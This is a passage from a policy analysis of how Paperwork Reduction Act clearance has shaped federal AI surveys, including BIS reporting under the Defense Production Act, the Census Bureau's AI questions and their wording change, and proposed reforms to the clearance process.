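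BIS took a different approach to another part of the Defense Production Act, proposing a new clearance in February 2026 in a Federal Register notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*. The clearance would cover orders and demands for information under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, which lets the government require companies to fill defense orders first and control how they distribute scarce materials. BIS had no clearance for these because it had not issued an allocation order, administrative subpoena or demand for information under the system in more than ten years. It decided to seek one after President Trump authorized requirements for domestic sales of copper in July 2025.

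The bureau expected 500 respondents to spend 18 hours each, or 9,000 hours a year, and opened a 60-day comment period on the proposal. The AI reports would have taken a little over half as many hours in total, but at least 18 times as many for each company, and BIS had planned no new clearance for them. The legal explanation for the difference is that the priorities system concerns orders to companies and compliance with them, which a clearance for industry studies does not obviously cover. Still, the proposal shows that BIS was willing to seek a separate clearance when a subject was unfamiliar, as questions about AI safety also were.

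A new AI survey would also depend on Congress, because most of the Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. A few provisions are permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), but section 705 is not one of them. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, and Congress has since extended it for short periods. The latest extension moved the expiration date from 30 September to 11 December 2026 (Congressional Record, 2026). The President signed it on 2 September as part of a stopgap spending law.

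Section 705 is in force in early December 2026 but expires within days unless Congress extends it again. Its expiration would not by itself cancel control number 0694-0119. BIS could still ask AI developers to answer a survey voluntarily under a valid clearance, but it could no longer use section 705 to make them answer a new one.

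## Does clearance limit what the government can learn about AI?

The case against clearance is that AI changes within months, while clearance adds months before an agency can ask a new question. Agencies respond by asking late, asking fewer than ten companies, or not asking at all. As a result, the government knows less about AI than it could. Mechanick (2025), who had earlier worked in OIRA's front office, makes a general version of this argument in *How to fix the Paperwork Reduction Act*, written for the Niskanen Center, a Washington policy institute.

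AI use changes quickly. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that the share of businesses using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, based on the Census Bureau's main survey of AI use. At that pace, the share rises by almost half in nine months. An agency with an approved survey can track this growth without returning to OIRA. Delay matters when the agency needs to ask a new question, such as whether AI has changed whom a company hires.

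### How long clearance takes, and what OIRA changes

Mechanick puts the average time from a finished draft to approval at nine months. He says an agency needs four or five months to get through both comment periods, and that much of the rest goes to layers of internal review, which often cause more delay than public comment. He argues that agencies have little reason to speed up their own reviewers while the Act makes them wait anyway. This is plausible, but he does not test it directly.

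Agency staff also have reason to be cautious, because an official can get into serious trouble for wrongly skipping clearance but almost never for requiring it needlessly. In 2016 OMB told agencies that they could usually watch people try out a form without clearance. Some agency officials kept requiring clearance for years, and OMB repeated the advice in 2024.

Few members of the public use the comment periods. The Government Accountability Office estimated that 7% of the 60-day notices for a sample of collections approved in May 2004 drew any comment. Stuart Shapiro, a scholar of the Act, found 8.7% in 2012. He also estimated that OMB improves a few hundred of the few thousand collections it reviews each year. These figures are old and cover collections on every subject, not just AI. Together with OIRA's high approval rate, they suggest that clearance limits what the government can learn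 mainly by delaying and discouraging requests, and only rarely by refusing them.

Mechanick writes that clearance leads agencies to put off or abandon useful surveys, and that the loss is probably immense but hard to quantify. He gives no count of abandoned surveys.

### The Business Trends and Outlook Survey

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey tracks business conditions in near real time. Its sample contains about 1.2 million nonfarm businesses with employees. The bureau divides these businesses into six panels and contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questionnaire once every 12 weeks for a year. Answering is voluntary and takes about 10 minutes online. Only 10 to 15% respond, according to *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag 2026). The bureau still received about 20,000 responses per round in late 2025.

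The Census Bureau added AI questions on 11 September 2023, at the start of the survey's second year. It probably got them approved through a request it had announced only 47 days earlier, on 26 July (U.S. Census Bureau, 2023). The notice opened a 30-day comment period and relied on an earlier 60-day comment period from November 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out. The bureau also ran a longer supplement of AI questions during the survey's second year.

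Repeating the supplement took much longer. The bureau published a 60-day notice on 18 December 2024 and received no comments. It told OMB in *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A 2.26.2025* (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025) that it could not yet test the new questions because its separate request for cognitive testing (asking people how they understand a draft question) was "on hold". It published the 30-day notice on 31 March (U.S. Census Bureau, 2025).

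OMB approved the survey's three-year extension on 29 May, on the condition that the bureau send back the final AI questions after testing. The U.S. Census Bureau did so in its *Non-Substantive Change Request* (2025). Businesses answered the supplement from 17 November 2025 to 8 February 2026, and the data were available by 7 May, according to the bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data Release* (2026).

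| Date | Step | Days since first notice |
|---|---|---|
| 18 December 2024 | 60-day notice | 0 |
| 26 February 2025 | Testing request on hold at OMB | 70 |
| 31 March 2025 | 30-day notice | 103 |
| 29 May 2025 | OMB approves the extension | 162 |
| 20 June 2025 | Testing ends | 184 |
| 17 November 2025 | Supplement begins | 334 |

More than half of the 334 days came after OMB's approval. In May the bureau planned to start the supplement on 6 October. It later moved the start to December, then began in November. The bureau gave no reason for these changes in its filings, so there is not enough evidence to attribute the months after approval to clearance.

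The hold on testing is better evidence against OMB because it delayed the step that makes questions easier to answer. The bureau did not explain the hold, and its length is uncertain. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Supporting Statement A 5.27.2025* (2025) repeated that testing was on hold, but the bureau finished two rounds of tests 24 days later, so it may have left an old passage in the document.

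OMB was flexible in one respect, letting the bureau submit the tested questions as a "non-substantive change", which needs OMB's agreement but no new public comment. A third notice would have added at least another month.

### How the wording changed the answer

Until October 2025, the bureau asked whether a business had used AI in the previous two weeks "in producing goods or services". In November it changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions". A furniture maker that used a chatbot only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

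The measured rate of AI use had risen from about 4% of businesses in late 2023 to about 10% in September 2025. The new wording raised it to 17%, adding about seven percentage points at once, compared with 3.9 points of growth over the whole previous year. The change also altered comparisons between industries. Allen found that the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported rates between 17% and 20% from December to May, so the jump does not look like the start of a surge.

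The old figures were misleading. According to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), several early papers took them as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms, even though 35 to 40% of workers reported using it on the job. In the European Union, only about 21% of businesses that use AI use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales. Extrapolating from European data, the St. Louis Fed's economists estimated that about 34% of U.S. firms used AI for some purpose in early 2025. The new question still produces only half that figure, possibly because the European survey has businesses choose from a list of eight specific technologies.

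Estimates of AI use depend on the unit of measurement as much as on the wording of the question. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney et al., 2026) found that 18% of firms used AI during the second supplement, but 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is higher because large firms use AI more.

Allen explains that the bureau chose the narrow wording to capture significant uses of AI. Clearance did not cause that choice, but it did not correct it either. OMB had approved the old wording, and nobody commented on the bureau's December 2024 notice. In May 2025 the bureau still told OMB that the core AI questions would stay the same, so it probably submitted the new wording with the final supplement. If so, a change that raised the national figure by about 70% needed no new public comment.

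The bureau went back to OMB in September 2026, though its approval runs until 31 May 2028, the date that the U.S. Census Bureau prints on the questionnaire. Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) summarizes the notice, Federal Register document 2026-18304. The bureau proposed to repeat the AI supplement with small changes and to add a regular question about business uncertainty. It also proposed to ask three AI questions in every round:

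- whether the business uses generative AI
- how AI has affected its total number of employees
- how AI has affected its new employees.

Only businesses that report using AI would see the questions. The notice appeared on 9 September and opened a 30-day comment period. If OMB had the package by then, its 60-day review period ended on 8 November. The bureau had already tested the changes, so it did not have to wait between approval and final questions as it had the previous year.

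### Whether agencies ask late, ask fewer companies or stay silent

The Census Bureau's experience supports the claim that agencies ask late, but clearance is only one cause. The bureau's larger Annual Business Survey includes AI questions only in some years, and processing takes a long time, which faster clearance would not change. The 2023 questions covered 2020 to 2022, and the bureau released the answers in fall 2024. In mid-2026, the Annual Integrated Economic Survey, another large business survey, had data available only for 2023.

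There is less evidence that agencies limit how many companies they question in order to avoid clearance. The Federal Trade Commission sent its AI orders to five companies and then to seven, which could be because it was avoiding the Act or because it only wanted answers from those companies. A memo or testimony showing that staff had considered a longer list and shortened it would be much stronger evidence than the numbers.

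An earlier dispute gives some reason for caution about blaming clearance. After the 1973 oil embargo, critics blamed OMB's review of questionnaires for the failure of the Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Power Commission to complete investigations of the oil and gas industries. Congress responded by removing independent regulatory agencies from OMB's review, and they stayed outside it until the 1980 Act. But Mechanick recounts that the Federal Trade Commission itself said the review had not significantly slowed its investigations.

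Besides the Census Bureau's work on AI, the Labor Department proposed AI questions for the American Time Use Survey in a Federal Register (2026) notice of 10 July. Comments closed on 8 September. Even if the department had sent the questions to OMB that day, OMB could not have approved them before 8 October. Clearance delays the questions but does not prevent the department from asking them.

No evidence shows that clearance delayed BIS. Its generic clearance probably helped it meet the President's deadline for the first AI survey, which suggests that the Act can accommodate an urgent survey if an agency has prepared for one. Most of the time spent on the reporting rule went to writing it. BIS proposed the rule more than ten months after the order, and President Trump removed the mandate by revoking the order 131 days later.

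### What the government gains from review

OIRA sees requests from every agency, so it can notice duplication that a single agency would miss. Mechanick describes how OIRA found that Customs and Border Protection and the Coast Guard were collecting the same data from commercial ships, and worked with Customs to remove the overlap. OIRA also noticed that 95% of truck drivers' mandatory inspection reports recorded no defects. The motor carrier agency then stopped requiring reports when there were no defects, so it could concentrate on the reports that listed them.

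AI surveys need this kind of coordination. Several agencies now ask about AI, and Goldschlag warns that vague or narrow definitions can make AI use look higher or lower than it is. OIRA can require agencies to use common statistical standards as a condition of approval. If it required a shared definition of AI use, officials could compare answers from businesses and workers more easily. But clearance does not always bring this benefit, as the two years of narrow wording show.

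Public comment can also help, though useful comments are rare. When the Census Bureau planned to drop software spending from its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Comments on Revision to the Annual Integrated Economic Survey* urged it to keep that item and add one on AI spending. The bureau has since planned an AI spending question for the 2025 survey. The comment may not have caused that decision, but the notice let outsiders raise the problem before the questionnaire went out.

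The public record is valuable even when nobody comments. The hold on the Census Bureau's testing is known because the bureau had to file a statement justifying its survey. Finding such documents takes patience, however, because OIRA's website limits searches to 1,000 results and gives software no standard way to retrieve its data (Marcum 2026, *reginfo-tools*). Marcum, a former OIRA official, wrote his own programs to get around these limits.

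Faster routes partly address the complaint about delay. According to Mechanick, OIRA reviews individual surveys under a generic clearance within 10 business days. Emergency approval can be even faster, but it is temporary. Neither route suits a new, permanent survey of AI developers on a subject that no existing clearance covers. The argument against clearance is strongest for such a survey, because the agency must go through the ordinary process.

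### What Mechanick's reforms would change

Mechanick would replace the two comment periods with a single 30-day period for most collections. OMB would start its review at the same time and decide within 30 days after comments closed. The whole process for the time use survey would have ended by 8 September 2026, the day the first comment period actually closed.

The same reform could have let OMB decide on the Census Bureau's survey on 16 February 2025 instead of 29 May, if the bureau had been ready to submit everything with its first notice. But the bureau did not finish testing its AI questions until June, so the supplement might not have started any sooner. The reform also would not speed up the changes proposed in September 2026, because the bureau already uses a single 30-day comment period for substantive revisions to this survey.

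For a survey in continuous use, an agency could skip formal comment if it regularly reviewed the questions using feedback from the people who answer them. This would suit a survey that goes out every two weeks. But every change of wording can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, so the Census Bureau would need to test a new question alongside the old one before replacing it.

Mechanick would also let OMB waive public comment when it is "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", the standard that already applies to regulations. Such an approval could last as long as an ordinary one, so after a serious AI incident an agency could quickly send developers a standard form and keep using it beyond 180 days. This would help most when the government cannot predict what it will need to ask. It would also remove public scrutiny of forms that may be burdensome and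 long-lasting, so OMB should have to publish the questions and its reasons for waiving comment.

A separate waiver would cover clearly voluntary collections, which could go ahead after no more than five business days. The Census Bureau's survey is voluntary but would probably not qualify, because Mechanick would keep full review for collections whose statistical methods need checking. A simple voluntary form for AI developers might qualify, but a form based on the White House's October demand for incident reports would not, because officials said reporting "is not optional".

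Writing generic clearance into the statute would protect it from legal challenge. Mechanick worries about such challenges because the Supreme Court, in its 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, told courts to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The reform would strengthen BIS's position against a company that disputed its generic control number. It would not by itself fix the main weakness of BIS's plan for quarterly AI reports, which was that the public could not see the exact questions.

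He would also extend the maximum approval period from three years to five. OIRA would then have fewer routine renewals to review and more time for difficult requests, but the change would do little directly for an AI survey whose questions change every year.

Mechanick would keep the ten-person threshold because a threshold of 50 would let an agency demand information from every major AI company without review, which he says could be extremely burdensome. His other reforms would make review quicker. His position is persuasive because a questionnaire to a whole industry should be reviewed, but that review need not take nine months.

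### New reporting proposals in 2026

Proposals for new AI reporting in 2026 include a June House bill on dangerous capabilities, a Senate bill on voluntary workforce data, and an October framework from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The Paperwork Reduction Act applies to new federal information collections by default, so a bill that does not mention the Act leaves its clearance requirement in place. A framework can only recommend that Congress waive that requirement.

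Workforce reporting would still be subject to the Act if it were voluntary. For reports on dangerous capabilities, the Act's effect depends largely on how specific the statute is. If Congress ordered developers to report particular test results, OMB would have less to review, and developers could not use a missing control number as a defense. If Congress only authorized an agency to ask, full review and the public protection provision would both apply.
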